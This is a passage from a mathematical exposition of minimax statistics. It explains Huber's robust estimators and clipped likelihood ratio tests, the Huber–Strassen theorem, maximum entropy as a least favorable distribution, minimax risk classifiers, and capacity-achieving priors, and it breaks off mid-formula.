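The difference c − a can be as large as 2/3, so the agent should choose t = 1, which is the original plan. A coin toss would have a worst-case total of 2/3. Ordinary conditioning leads the agent to toss a coin because it drops the constant and divides each distribution's remaining loss by a + c. With only one distribution in the set, neither change affects the choice, so the infra-Bayesian update leads to the same decision as Bayes' rule.

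The drawback is that the updated beliefs depend on the loss function and on what the agent would have done after the other signal. Those who think only the remaining possibilities should matter will object that an agent who has seen X = 0 has no reason to count losses from X = 1. But an agent who ignores those losses while keeping the worst-case criterion will toss the coin, accepting an error of 1/2 where the plan guaranteed 1/3.

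## Huber's least favorable distributions for contaminated data

Peter Huber's 1964 paper on contaminated data considers n measurements of an unknown quantity θ. Most of the errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but a share ε may come from anywhere, such as a faulty instrument or a misplaced decimal point. The error distribution is then

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution and H is any distribution symmetric around zero. Nature chooses H, and the statistician has to choose an estimator of θ without knowing it.

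### Why Nature minimizes Fisher information

Huber looked for the best *M-estimator*, which picks the θ that minimizes the sum of ρ(xᵢ − θ) for some symmetric convex function ρ. Taking ρ(t) = t²/2 gives the sample mean, and ρ(t) = |t| gives the median. The derivative ψ = ρ′ measures how strongly an observation influences the estimate. For the mean, this influence is proportional to the observation's distance from the estimate, so a single outlier can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

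In large samples, the estimate is approximately normal around θ with variance V(ψ, F)/n, where

V(ψ, F) = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²

and the expectations are under F. As Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe it, Huber made this *asymptotic variance* the payoff of a game in which the statistician picks ψ and Nature picks F. The variance in a finite sample would not work as a payoff. There is always some chance that every observation is bad, and Nature can use it to give any estimate that stays within the range of the data an unlimited variance.

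Suppose Nature moves first and the statistician knows the density f of F. Write s = −f′/f for the negative slope of the log density. Integration by parts gives E[ψ′] = E[ψs], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (E[ψs])² is at most E[ψ²]E[s²]. Therefore

V(ψ, F) ≥ 1/I(F), where I(F) = E[s²] = ∫ f′(x)²/f(x) dx.

I(F) is the Fisher information, the same quantity that determines the Bayes risk for a normal mean. The two sides are equal when ψ is proportional to s, in which case the M-estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for f. The lowest variance the statistician can achieve against a known F is therefore 1/I(F), so if Nature moves first, its best choice is the F with the least Fisher information.

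### The least favorable density

Contamination can only add to the normal part, so f(x) is at least (1 − ε)φ(x) everywhere, where φ is the normal density. To reduce the information, Nature has to flatten the log density. The normal log density has slope −x, which is steepest in the tails, so Nature presumably adds all the contamination there.

We can find the shape of the tails by writing f = g², which turns the Fisher information into 4∫g′². Where f is above its lower limit, a minimum requires g″ to be a constant multiple of g, and the solutions that decay steadily are exponential. The least favorable density is therefore

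- f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,
- f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k.

The pieces meet at k with the same height and slope. The total probability is one if

2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k = 1/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.05, the right side is 1.0526. At k = 1.40, the left side is 0.8385 + 0.2139 = 1.0524, so k is about 1.40.

The score s for this density equals x between −k and k, −k below that range, and k above it. The maximum likelihood estimator for f₀ is therefore Huber's estimator, which uses ρ(t) = t²/2 for |t| ≤ k and ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 for larger |t|. This loss is quadratic for nearby observations, like the loss that gives the mean, and linear for distant ones, like the loss that gives the median.

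To check that the pair is a saddle point, fix Huber's ψ and let Nature vary H:

V(ψ, F) = [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ²] + εE_H[ψ²]] / [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ′] + εE_H[ψ′]]².

Nature does best with a large numerator and a small denominator. Since ψ² is at most k² and ψ′ is at least 0, putting all of H beyond ±k makes the numerator as large and the denominator as small as possible, and f₀ does this. Nature's f₀ and the statistician's Huber estimator are therefore best replies to each other. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) gives the same result for any smooth, symmetric, log-concave density in place of the normal.

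For ε = 0.05, the value of the game is 1/I(F₀) ≈ 1.26. The asymptotic variances of the three estimators are:

| Estimator | Clean normal data | Worst case with 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | Unlimited |
| Huber, k = 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.74 |

The estimator is also Bayes-optimal in the limit of large samples. A Bayesian who believes the errors have density f₀ and has a smooth prior for θ will arrive at nearly the same estimate.

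### Why the worst outliers are moderate

The tails of f₀ are surprisingly light. With ε = 0.05, half of the contaminating observations lie within about 2.8 of θ, and fewer than 3% are more than 5 away.

More extreme outliers than these would not increase the variance of Huber's estimator, because an observation 3,000 units away has no more influence on the estimate than one 3 units away. Every symmetric H that lies entirely beyond ±k gives the same variance, 1.26, so each is a worst-case distribution for this fixed estimator. But a statistician who knew that all the bad data were thousands of units away could discard them and reach a variance of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Under f₀, the bad observations overlap with the tails of the good ones, and no M-estimator can do better than 1.26 even when the statistician knows f₀.

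The least favorable distribution changes shape if Nature can also remove probability from the middle. Loh describes Huber's solution when F may be any distribution whose cumulative probabilities are within ε of the normal ones. The tails are still exponential, but the density in the center is now proportional to a squared cosine, the shape Bickel found for a normal mean on a wide interval. In both problems, Nature minimizes Fisher information.

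### Lopsided contamination and many parameters

These results depend on H being symmetric. If the bad data all fall on one side, the estimate has a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) notes that lower bounds based on Fisher information do not account for this bias.

Loh shows that the median has the smallest worst-case bias among estimators that shift along with the data. This bias, b, solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2 and is about 0.066 for ε = 0.05. The proof uses two distributions that contamination can produce, which are shifted copies of each other, symmetric around b and −b. Any estimator that shifts with the data gives answers 2b apart on these distributions, so it is off by at least b on one of them. With 300 observations, the worst-case standard error of Huber's estimator under symmetric contamination is also about 0.065,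 so in larger samples the bias can matter more than the variance. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, therefore allow asymmetric contamination and minimize criteria that combine bias and variance.

The statistician also has to know ε to choose k. According to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), users commonly tune such estimators for efficiency on clean normal data and compute their standard errors as if there were no contamination.

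Donoho and Montanari examine what happens in regression when the number of coefficients grows with the sample. With m observations per coefficient, the worst-case variance of the best-tuned Huber estimator is

1/(I(F₀) − 1/m),

and it is infinite if I(F₀) is at most 1/m. For ε = 0.05, this gives 1.68 with five observations per coefficient and 3.38 with two. The worst case is no longer the reciprocal of the least Fisher information, although it approaches that value as m grows.

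With two observations per coefficient, the variance becomes unbounded once contamination reaches about 19%. In simulations with 500 observations and 250 coefficients, Donoho and Montanari moved the outliers from 2 to 100 units away. The standard error rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 with 5% contamination, but from 2 to 38 with 18.75%.

### Clipping the likelihood ratio

Outliers cause a similar problem in hypothesis testing. Suppose a statistician must decide whether independent observations come from P₀ or P₁, with densities p₀ and p₁. Without contamination, the best tests, called *Neyman–Pearson tests*, multiply the observations' likelihood ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) and compare the product with a threshold. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single ratio close to zero or infinity can distort the result.

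For example, let P₀ and P₁ be normal distributions with variance 1 and means −1 and 1, respectively. The ratio for an observation x is then e^(2x). Nine observations at −1 favor P₀ by a factor of e^18, but one more observation at 10 favors P₁ by a factor of e^20 and reverses the decision.

Huber's test replaces any likelihood ratio below a lower limit c′ with c′ and any ratio above an upper limit c″ with c″. If up to 5% of the data may be contaminated under each hypothesis, the limits in this example are about 0.15 and 6.6. The ten observations then favor P₀ by nearly four million to one.

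This is the ordinary likelihood ratio test for a least favorable pair of distributions, Q₀ and Q₁, with densities q₀ and q₁:

- q₀ equals (1 − ε)p₀ where p₁/p₀ is below c″, and (1 − ε)p₁/c″ elsewhere.
- q₁ equals (1 − ε)p₁ where p₁/p₀ is above c′, and c′(1 − ε)p₀ elsewhere.

Dividing q₁ by q₀ gives the clipped ratio, and requiring each density to integrate to one determines c′ and c″. The least favorable pair adds contamination to P₀ only where the data strongly favor P₁, and to P₁ only where they strongly favor P₀.

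The pair is least favorable because Q₀ makes large clipped ratios as likely as contamination of P₀ allows. Under any contaminated version of P₀, the probability that the clipped ratio exceeds a level t between c′ and c″ is at most (1 − ε) times the probability under P₀, plus ε. Q₀ reaches this limit for every such t because all of its contamination sits where the ratio is highest. Products of independent clipped ratios are therefore also most likely to be large under Q₀, so for any sample size and threshold, the test wrongly rejects P₀ most often under Q₀. By symmetry, it wrongly rejects P₁ most often under Q₁.

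The construction requires that the two sets of contaminated distributions do not overlap. In the example, they start to overlap when ε reaches about 0.41. Nature can then choose the same distribution under both hypotheses, which makes the data useless for telling the hypotheses apart.

### The Huber–Strassen theorem

Huber and Volker Strassen found a condition under which such a pair exists for many other kinds of neighborhood. Let v(A) be the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to an event A. Apart from some continuity requirements, v is a *2-alternating capacity* if

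v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B. Under contamination, v(A) = (1 − ε)P(A) + ε for every nonempty A. If A and B overlap, the two sides are equal. If they don't, the left side is smaller by ε, because the empty event has probability zero. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives two more examples. For *total variation* neighborhoods, in which no event's probability changes by more than ε, v(A) is the smaller of 1 and P(A) + ε. For a form of contamination that removes data instead of adding it, v(A) is the smaller of 1 and (1 + ε)P(A).

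Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, assume that each hypothesis contains every distribution whose probabilities are at most such a v. They prove that the minimax tests are then ordinary Neyman–Pearson tests between one fixed pair of distributions. Buja (1984), in *Simultaneously Least Favorable Experiments Part I*, emphasizes that this pair is least favorable simultaneously for all error levels and all prior weights on the two hypotheses.

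The condition matters because the events "the ratio exceeds t" are nested, each containing those for higher t. With a 2-alternating capacity, a single distribution can give every event in a nested family its highest probability at once. (Contamination on the whole real line violates one of the continuity requirements, because Nature can move the share ε off to infinity, but Huber's direct construction covers that case.)

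### Why one pair for all priors is a stronger result

An ordinary saddle point is specific to one prior and one loss, so changing either may change the least favorable distribution. Suppose a medical test has three possible readings, all equally likely for ill patients. For healthy patients, the doctor knows only that the readings follow some mixture of distributions A and B below. A wrong diagnosis has loss 1.

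| Distribution | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 4/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Healthy patients, A | 6/12 | 6/12 | 0 |
| Healthy patients, B | 10/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

If half of the patients are ill, the least favorable mixture has weight 0.4 on B, and the doctor's error rate is 0.35. If one patient in five is ill, the least favorable mixture is B alone, with an error rate of 0.20, while the mixture with weight 0.4 on B would give only 0.16. Each prior has its own saddle point, but no single mixture is least favorable for both.

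The set can be enlarged to include every distribution that gives no event a higher probability than A or B does. The enlarged set has the form the theorem requires. It contains the distribution (6/12, 5/12, 1/12), which is not a mixture of A and B and is least favorable for every proportion of ill patients. The doctor's error rate is then 0.375 when half the patients are ill and still 0.20 when one in five is.

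*Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) describes the pair as the two permitted distributions that are "as similar as possible". They minimize all *f-divergences*, which measure the difference between two distributions by averaging a convex function of their likelihood ratio. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) notes that the pair depends only on the sets of distributions, not on a particular cost function. Unlike the loss-dependent priors of the earlier problems, Q₀ and Q₁ can therefore serve as a Bayesian's fixed beliefs about the data, and they lead to minimax tests whatever the two error costs are.

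### When no such pair exists

Huber and Strassen found that their condition is also necessary, in a certain sense. Bednarski (1982) and *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests* (1988) prove converses of the theorem. A least favorable pair can still exist for particular hypotheses that violate the condition. Augustin's *Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability* presents results for more general sets.

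Some common neighborhoods have no such pair. *Neighborhoods as Nuisance Parameters?* (2014) reports, citing Lucien Birgé, that none exists for neighborhoods based on the *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of two densities. In such a neighborhood, Nature makes an event as likely as possible by scaling the density up by one factor on the event and down by another elsewhere. A different event requires a different distribution, even if it contains the first. Under contamination, Nature can put the extra probability in the smallest of several nested events, so one distribution makes them all as likely as possible.

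Huber's clipping result doesn't apply to neighborhoods based on relative entropy (the average log ratio of two densities). *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007) studies the minimax problem for these neighborhoods.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to more than two hypotheses. Two hypotheses give one likelihood ratio per observation, so the regions where different tests reject are nested, but three hypotheses give two ratios, and the decision regions for different priors need not be nested. Buja (1985), in *Simultaneously Least Favorable Experiments Part II*, writes that a literal analogue is "not going to hold anymore", but proves a partial result for classification under contamination. He also contaminates the prior over the classes by a share η and finds data distributions that are least favorable for all the resulting priors.

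His condition requires the ordinary classification rule to do at least as well in the worst case as always naming the same class, even if the whole share η of the prior goes to that class. Suppose the rule errs 10% of the time on three equally likely classes. With 5% contamination, its worst-case error rate is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 14.5%. Always naming one class is wrong 67% of the time, so the condition allows substantial changes to the prior.

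### Recent work on robust tests

When the least favorable pair for a neighborhood has no convenient formula, numerical optimization can find it. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) considers distributions obtained by moving probability a limited average distance from the observed sample. It computes the least favorable distributions from the data by solving a tractable optimization problem, then bases the robust test on them.

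*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) uses e-variables to build robust tests that let the statistician decide when to stop collecting data. Huber's clipped ratio q₁/q₀ is an e-variable because its expected value is 1 under Q₀ and no higher under any other contaminated version of P₀, since none of them makes large ratios more likely. Under any such contamination, the probability that the product of the ratios ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the statistician continues. This remains true if the contamination at each step depends on earlier observations. The paper extends the approach to hypotheses that each contain many distributions before contamination.

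A test designed for the least favorable pair may be slow when the actual contamination is milder than the worst case. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) addresses this for data with finitely many possible values. Its sequential test adapts to the observations and is meant to stop as early as the actual distribution allows.

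## Maximum entropy as the worst case

In Huber's estimation game the payoff is a variance, so Nature's best choice is the distribution with the least Fisher information. When the learner announces probabilities instead of an estimate, Nature's best choice is often the distribution with the most entropy. Suppose the learner gives each possible outcome x a probability q(x) and incurs the *log loss*, −log q(x), when x occurs. With base-2 logarithms, the learner loses 1 bit if the outcome had a forecast probability of 1/2 and 3 bits if it had 1/8.

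If the outcomes follow a distribution P with probabilities p(x), the expected loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖q).

Here H(P) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the *entropy* of P, and D(P‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) is the relative entropy, which is zero if q matches P and positive otherwise. The best forecast is P itself, so the Bayes risk of P is its entropy. The least favorable distribution in an ambiguity set is therefore the one with the largest entropy. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had promoted the same choice since the 1950s as a principle of inference for choosing a distribution when only some facts about it are known.

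*Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (Topsøe, 1979) derives the maximum entropy principle from a game. An observer picks a code for the outcomes to minimize the average codeword length, and Nature picks a distribution from a set to maximize it. An ideal code for a distribution q gives outcome x a codeword of −log₂ q(x) bits, so the average length is the expected log loss. Topsøe proved that if the set is convex and its entropies are bounded, the value of the game is the supremum of those entropies and exactly one code is optimal.

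The proof is short when some P\* in the set has the largest entropy, H\*. Take any other P in the set and form the mixture M = (1 − t)P\* + tP. The entropy of a mixture equals the average entropy of its parts plus their average relative entropy to the mixture. Since M is also in the set,

H\* ≥ H(M) ≥ (1 − t)H\* + tH(P) + tD(P‖M).

Subtracting (1 − t)H\*, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives H(P) + D(P‖P\*) ≤ H\*. The left side is the expected loss of forecasting P\* when the truth is P, so this forecast never has an expected loss above H\*. No forecast can guarantee a lower expected loss, because H\* is the Bayes risk of P\*.

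The argument uses the convexity of the set to ensure that it contains M. If a coin's probability of heads can only be 0.1 or 0.9, both distributions have an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the robust forecast is one half, which always loses 1 bit.

### When only an average is known

Often the ambiguity set contains every distribution under which some statistic T(x) has a known mean τ. Grünwald and Dawid give a proof for this case that needs no mixtures. Suppose some distribution of the form

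p\*(x) = exp(−β₀ − βT(x))

has the required mean. Distributions of this form make up an *exponential family*. With natural logarithms, the loss of forecasting p\* is β₀ + βT(x), which is linear in T. Its expected value is β₀ + βτ under every distribution in the set, so the forecast is an equalizer rule. It is also the Bayes rule for p\*, which belongs to the set, so p\* is least favorable and the forecast is minimax.

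Suppose a forecaster knows only that a die has a mean of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. The maximum entropy distribution makes each face about 1.449 times as likely as the one below it, so the probabilities rise from 0.054 for a 1 to 0.347 for a 6. A forecaster who uses it loses 4.20 bits on a roll of 1 and 0.535 bits less for each step up, so the expected loss is 2.33 bits for every die with mean 4.5. A forecast of 1/6 for each face would lose 2.58 bits, so knowing the mean reduces the expected loss by 0.26 bits for any such die.

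One such die shows 1 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7. Someone who knew this would lose only 0.88 bits, while the robust forecaster still loses 2.33. (Measuring losses relative to the best model would give a different game, with a different least favorable distribution.)

With infinitely many outcomes, the set may contain no distribution of maximum entropy. Topsøe discusses an example from Ingarden and Urbanik in which outcome i has an energy of log(i + 2) + 3 log log(i + 2), for i = 1, 2, 3, …, and the observer knows the mean energy. If that mean is above about 2.99, the entropies in the set approach an upper limit that none of them reaches. The observer still has a unique optimal code, and its expected length is the same under every permitted distribution. But the distribution that matches the code has a mean energy of only about 2.99, so the constraint excludes it. The minimax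 rule is then Bayes-optimal only for a distribution the observer knows to be false. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) consider equilibrium in the code-length game a more basic principle than maximum entropy.

### Entropy for any loss

Grünwald and Dawid extend the result by defining the *generalized entropy* of P as its Bayes risk under whatever loss applies. For squared error, it is the variance. For zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, it is 1 minus the probability of the most likely outcome. For the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and 1 if it occurred or 0 if it did not, it is 1 − Σ p(x)².

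With this definition, "least favorable" and "maximum generalized entropy" mean the same thing. Grünwald and Dawid prove that such a distribution exists when there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded, and the ambiguity set is closed and convex. If the set of achievable risks is also closed, some Bayes rule for that distribution is robust.

When the constraint is a known mean, they also show how to find the rule by looking for a distribution in the set with a Bayes rule whose loss is linear in T(x), as the log loss was for the exponential family. If no rule has linear loss on every outcome, the loss only needs to be linear where the distribution has weight and on or below the same line elsewhere.

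The least favorable die with mean 4.5 depends on the loss:

| Loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 2.33 bits |
| Brier score | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 0.776 |
| Zero-one loss | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Under the Brier score, the probabilities rise by equal steps instead of equal factors. Under zero-one loss, the worst-case distribution minimizes the probability of the most likely face. For m between 0.2 and 0.25, if no face has probability above m, the die's mean is at most 2 + 10m. A mean of 4.5 therefore requires m to be at least 0.25, and only the uniform distribution on 3, 4, 5 and 6 has that mean with m equal to 0.25.

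The solution for one loss can be useless for another. If the forecast is the last row, the log loss is infinite when the die shows a 1. The most likely face in the first row is 6, but always guessing 6 is wrong every time if the die shows only 4 and 5, equally often.

### Which Bayes rule is robust

Against the uniform distribution on 3 to 6, every way of guessing among those four faces is wrong with probability 3/4. All these rules are Bayes rules, but their guarantees differ:

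| Guessing rule | Error if uniform on 3–6 | Error if 1 has probability 0.3 and 6 has 0.7 | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 6 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Guess 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Guess them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The second rule copies the least favorable distribution, which would be right under log loss or the Brier score. Under zero-one loss it fails because Nature can move probability to faces the learner never guesses. The worst case is a die that shows 2 with probability 0.375 and 6 with probability 0.625.

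When the die shows a face x from 2 to 6, the third rule is right with probability (x − 2)/10. When it shows a 1, the rule is right with probability 0, which is above the formula's value of −0.1. So for every permitted die, the rule's overall chance of being right is at least (4.5 − 2)/10 = 1/4.

A robust rule must have this linear form on the faces 3 to 6. Starting from the uniform distribution, Nature can shift a little probability from 3 and 6 to 4 and 5, or the other way, without changing the mean. If one of these shifts lowered the error, the other would raise it above 3/4. By the same argument for other shifts, the guessing probabilities must rise by equal steps. The steps must be at least 0.1 to protect against a die that sometimes shows 2, and they can be as large as 1/6. With steps of 1/6, the learner never guesses 3 and guesses 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

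Knowing the least favorable distribution may not be enough to find the robust rule, as in the doctor's problem. When the learner knows nothing about a coin, that distribution doesn't rule out any way of guessing, and Grünwald and Dawid describe it as "of no help whatsoever" in finding the robust one.

Log loss and the Brier score avoid this difficulty on finitely many outcomes because each distribution has only one best forecast. The difficulty can still arise for log loss on a continuous scale. Grünwald and Dawid consider all distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, where the standard normal density is the robust forecast. Halving that density only at −1 and 1 doesn't change its expected loss under the normal distribution, since those points have probability zero. But the set also contains the distribution that puts probability one half on each point, and under that distribution the altered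 forecast's expected loss is log 2 higher than the original's.

### Logistic regression as a robust rule

A classifier sees features X before it predicts a label Y, so the relevant Bayes risk is the expected loss of the best prediction given X, called the *conditional entropy*. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) maximizes this entropy over joint distributions of X and Y that match the training data in the distribution of X and in the average products of features and labels. The relationship between X and Y is otherwise unrestricted.

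Under log loss the robust rule is logistic regression. For labels 0 and 1, this model gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−β·x)), so its loss is

log(1 + e^(β·x)) − yβ·x.

The average of the first term depends only on the distribution of the features, and the average of the second only on the average of yx. Both are fixed, so the model's expected loss equals its training loss under every distribution in the set. At the maximum-likelihood β, if it exists, the model reproduces the observed average of yx. Combining the observed features with the model's label probabilities therefore gives a distribution in the set. Logistic regression is the Bayes rule for that distribution, so the distribution is least favorable.

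The same reasoning applies to squared error if the set also fixes the average of Y². The robust rule is then ordinary least squares, even though the learner could have used any function of the features. In both cases a standard method is minimax without any change.

This robustness is limited because the set allows no change in the features and the guaranteed loss is just the training loss. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald point out in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (2022) that for any finite sample such a set does not contain the true distribution, so the worst case does not bound the loss on new data. Farnia and Tse partly address the problem by letting the average products differ from their observed values by up to a chosen amount. They show that this corresponds to adding regularization, a penalty on large coefficients, and use it to bound the worst-case error on new data.

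Zero-one loss leads to a new classifier, which Farnia and Tse call the *maximum entropy machine*. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable in general. The robust problem is easier because the conditional entropy is concave and the set is convex. For labels −1 and +1 and a score s = β·x, it comes down to minimizing the average of

max{0, (1 − ys)/2, −ys}.

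The resulting rule is randomized. If it predicts +1 with probability (1 + s)/2, cut off at 0 and 1, the expression above equals the chance of an error for scores between −1 and 1 and is never below it for other scores. As with the die, the chance of a right answer is linear in the score until it reaches 0 or 1. Farnia and Tse must rely here on the weaker form of their minimax theorem, which guarantees only that some Bayes rule is robust. In their experiments, the method could outperform other linear classifiers, including the support vector machine, a standard method that minimizes a similar loss chosen for convenience.

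### Minimax risk classifiers

*Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020) introduced *minimax risk classifiers*. Of all classification rules, these have the smallest worst-case error probability over an ambiguity set of distributions, which can contain the true one. In the 2022 version, the set contains every joint distribution of features and labels for which the averages of certain functions Φ(x, y) lie within λ of their sample averages. It does not fix the distribution of the features. If λ comes from 95% confidence intervals, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%. When it does, the minimax risk is an upper bound on the classifier's true error.

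The die example shows how this works without features. Suppose the learner has estimated the mean from past rolls, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 4.7. Guessing 3, 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 is still robust, but its worst-case error rises from 0.75 to 0.77. The least favorable die now has mean 4.3, with probability 0.08 on 2 and 0.23 on each higher face. The interval also gives a lower bound of about 0.70 on the rule's error, which occurs on a die with mean 4.7 that lands only on 1 and 6. The learner can report both bounds without setting aside any rolls for testing.

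For minimax risk classifiers, the 2020 paper likewise derives upper and lower bounds during training, and it reports accuracy competitive with leading methods on benchmark datasets. The 2022 paper adds faster optimization and bounds for when the set does not contain the true distribution. It also proves that with a rich enough Φ, the error approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows, whatever the true distribution is. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020) uses generalized entropy to extend the method to other losses.

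The guarantee can be loose if Φ captures little of the relationship between features and labels. A learner who knows only that a die has mean 4.5 accepts an error of 3/4, even if the die shows only 4 and 5. A learner who knew this would be wrong half the time. Adding functions to Φ shrinks the set of distributions, but the learner must then estimate more averages from the same data.

### Whether the duality justifies maximum entropy

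For someone who already accepts the worst-case criterion and uses log loss, the duality is a reason to maximize entropy. Grünwald and Dawid say that they neither advocate nor criticize either approach, and they warn that the worst-case criterion has problems too. They also concede that maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian updating and that, as one referee noted, their generalization has the same conflict.

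The conflict already appears when a fair coin decides which of two dice to roll, one with mean 2.5 and the other with mean 4.5, and the forecaster knows nothing else. Before learning how the coin fell, the forecaster can't rule out that the overall probabilities are uniform, so maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/3 to a roll of 1 or 6. Once the forecaster learns which die was chosen, maximum entropy gives that event a probability of 0.40 for either die. A Bayesian who knew they would assign 0.40 after learning which die was chosen would already assign 0.40 beforehand.

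Each forecast is minimax when the forecaster makes it. If the forecaster doesn't know which die it is, the hardest case is a pair of dice whose probabilities average to uniform. The hardest case for a forecaster who does know is a pair of exponentially tilted dice whose average is not uniform, so no single belief about the two dice supports both forecasts.

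## Log-loss prediction and capacity-achieving priors

Under plain log loss, the worst case is a distribution that nobody can predict well. A forecaster may care more about avoidable loss, which is the extra loss they incur by not knowing the true distribution.

Suppose the data x, which may be one outcome or a whole sequence, come from one of a class of models p_θ. If the forecaster announces probabilities q(x), the expected extra log loss is

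Σ p_θ(x) log(p_θ(x)/q(x)) = D(p_θ‖q).

This is the relative entropy, or *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, of p_θ from q. Information theorists call it *redundancy*, because a code designed for q uses that many extra bits on average when the data come from p_θ. It is the risk in a new game, with θ as the state.

### The redundancy-capacity theorem

For any prior w over the models, the average redundancy of a forecast q splits into two parts:

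Σ w(θ)D(p_θ‖q) = B(w) + D(m_w‖q).

Here m_w(x) = Σ w(θ)p_θ(x) is the *Bayes mixture* of the models, and B(w) = Σ w(θ)D(p_θ‖m_w). The last term is zero only if q equals m_w, so the mixture is the only Bayes rule and B(w) is the Bayes risk. B(w) is also the *mutual information* between the parameter and the data, which is the average number of bits the data reveal about θ. The least favorable prior maximizes this quantity, so it is the prior under which the forecaster expects to learn the most about θ.

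Claude Shannon had studied the same maximum in his work on communication. If a sender chooses θ and a receiver sees x, the models describe a noisy channel. The channel's *capacity*, C, is the largest mutual information over all priors. The *redundancy-capacity theorem* states that the minimax redundancy equals C. If a *capacity-achieving* prior w\* exists, its mixture m\* is the minimax forecast. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, credit Robert Gallager with the first proof.

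No forecast can guarantee a redundancy below C, because C is the Bayes risk of w\*. To show that m\* achieves C, we can adapt an argument from Bondaschi and Gastpar (2025), in *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction*. Move a small share t of the prior's weight to a single model θ, and let m_t be the new mixture. The new prior's mutual information is at most C. It is also at least

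(1 − t)C + tD(p_θ‖m_t),

because no forecast has an average redundancy below C under w\*. So D(p_θ‖m_t) is at most C, and letting t shrink to zero shows that D(p_θ‖m\*) is at most C for every θ. The average under w\* is exactly C, so every model with positive weight has redundancy exactly C.

Merhav and Feder also report a complete class result for this game. For any forecast, some mixture of the models has redundancy at least as low for every θ.

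According to Merhav and Feder, for any forecast and any ε > 0, the redundancy on long sequences is at least (1 − ε)C for most models. The total weight of the exceptions shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, whether measured under w\* or under a smooth prior that nearly achieves capacity. High redundancy is therefore not confined to a few unusual models, so the worst-case guarantee is not pessimistic for long sequences.

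### A coin that never lands heads

Suppose a coin is either fair or never lands heads, and the forecaster predicts one toss. If the forecaster assigns probability a to heads, the redundancy is −log₂(1 − a) for the coin that never lands heads and −1 − ½log₂(a(1 − a)) for the fair coin.

| Forecast probability of heads | Redundancy if the coin never lands heads | Redundancy if the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
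| 0.10 | 0.152 bits | 0.737 bits |
| 0.20 | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.415 bits | 0.208 bits |
| 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 |

The two are equal when 1 − a = 4a, so the minimax forecast gives heads a probability of 1/5. A prior with weight w on the fair coin produces the forecast w/2, so the least favorable prior puts 2/5 on the fair coin. The capacity is log₂(5/4), or about 0.322 bits. Under plain log loss, the least favorable prior would put all its weight on the fair coin, and the robust forecast would be one half. That forecast has a regret of one bit if the coin never lands heads.

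The same prior remains least favorable if the coin's probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2. For a fixed forecast, the redundancy is convex in that probability, so it can't exceed 0.322 bits between the two ends.

The least favorable prior changes with the number of tosses. With two tosses, it puts weight 0.428 on the fair coin, and the capacity is 0.558 bits. With ten, the weight is 0.499 and the capacity is 0.994 bits. By then the data almost always identify the coin, so not knowing it in advance adds nearly one bit to the forecaster's expected loss. In general, the capacity of a class of N models is at most log N, and it approaches this limit when the models can be reliably told apart from the data. A forecaster can keep the extra loss to at most log N by using a uniform mixture, which gives every sequence at least 1/N of its probability under any of the models.

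### Computing the prior

Most capacity-achieving priors have no simple formula. The *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published separately in 1972, computes them by repeating the update

new w(θ) ∝ w(θ)exp(D(p_θ‖m_w)),

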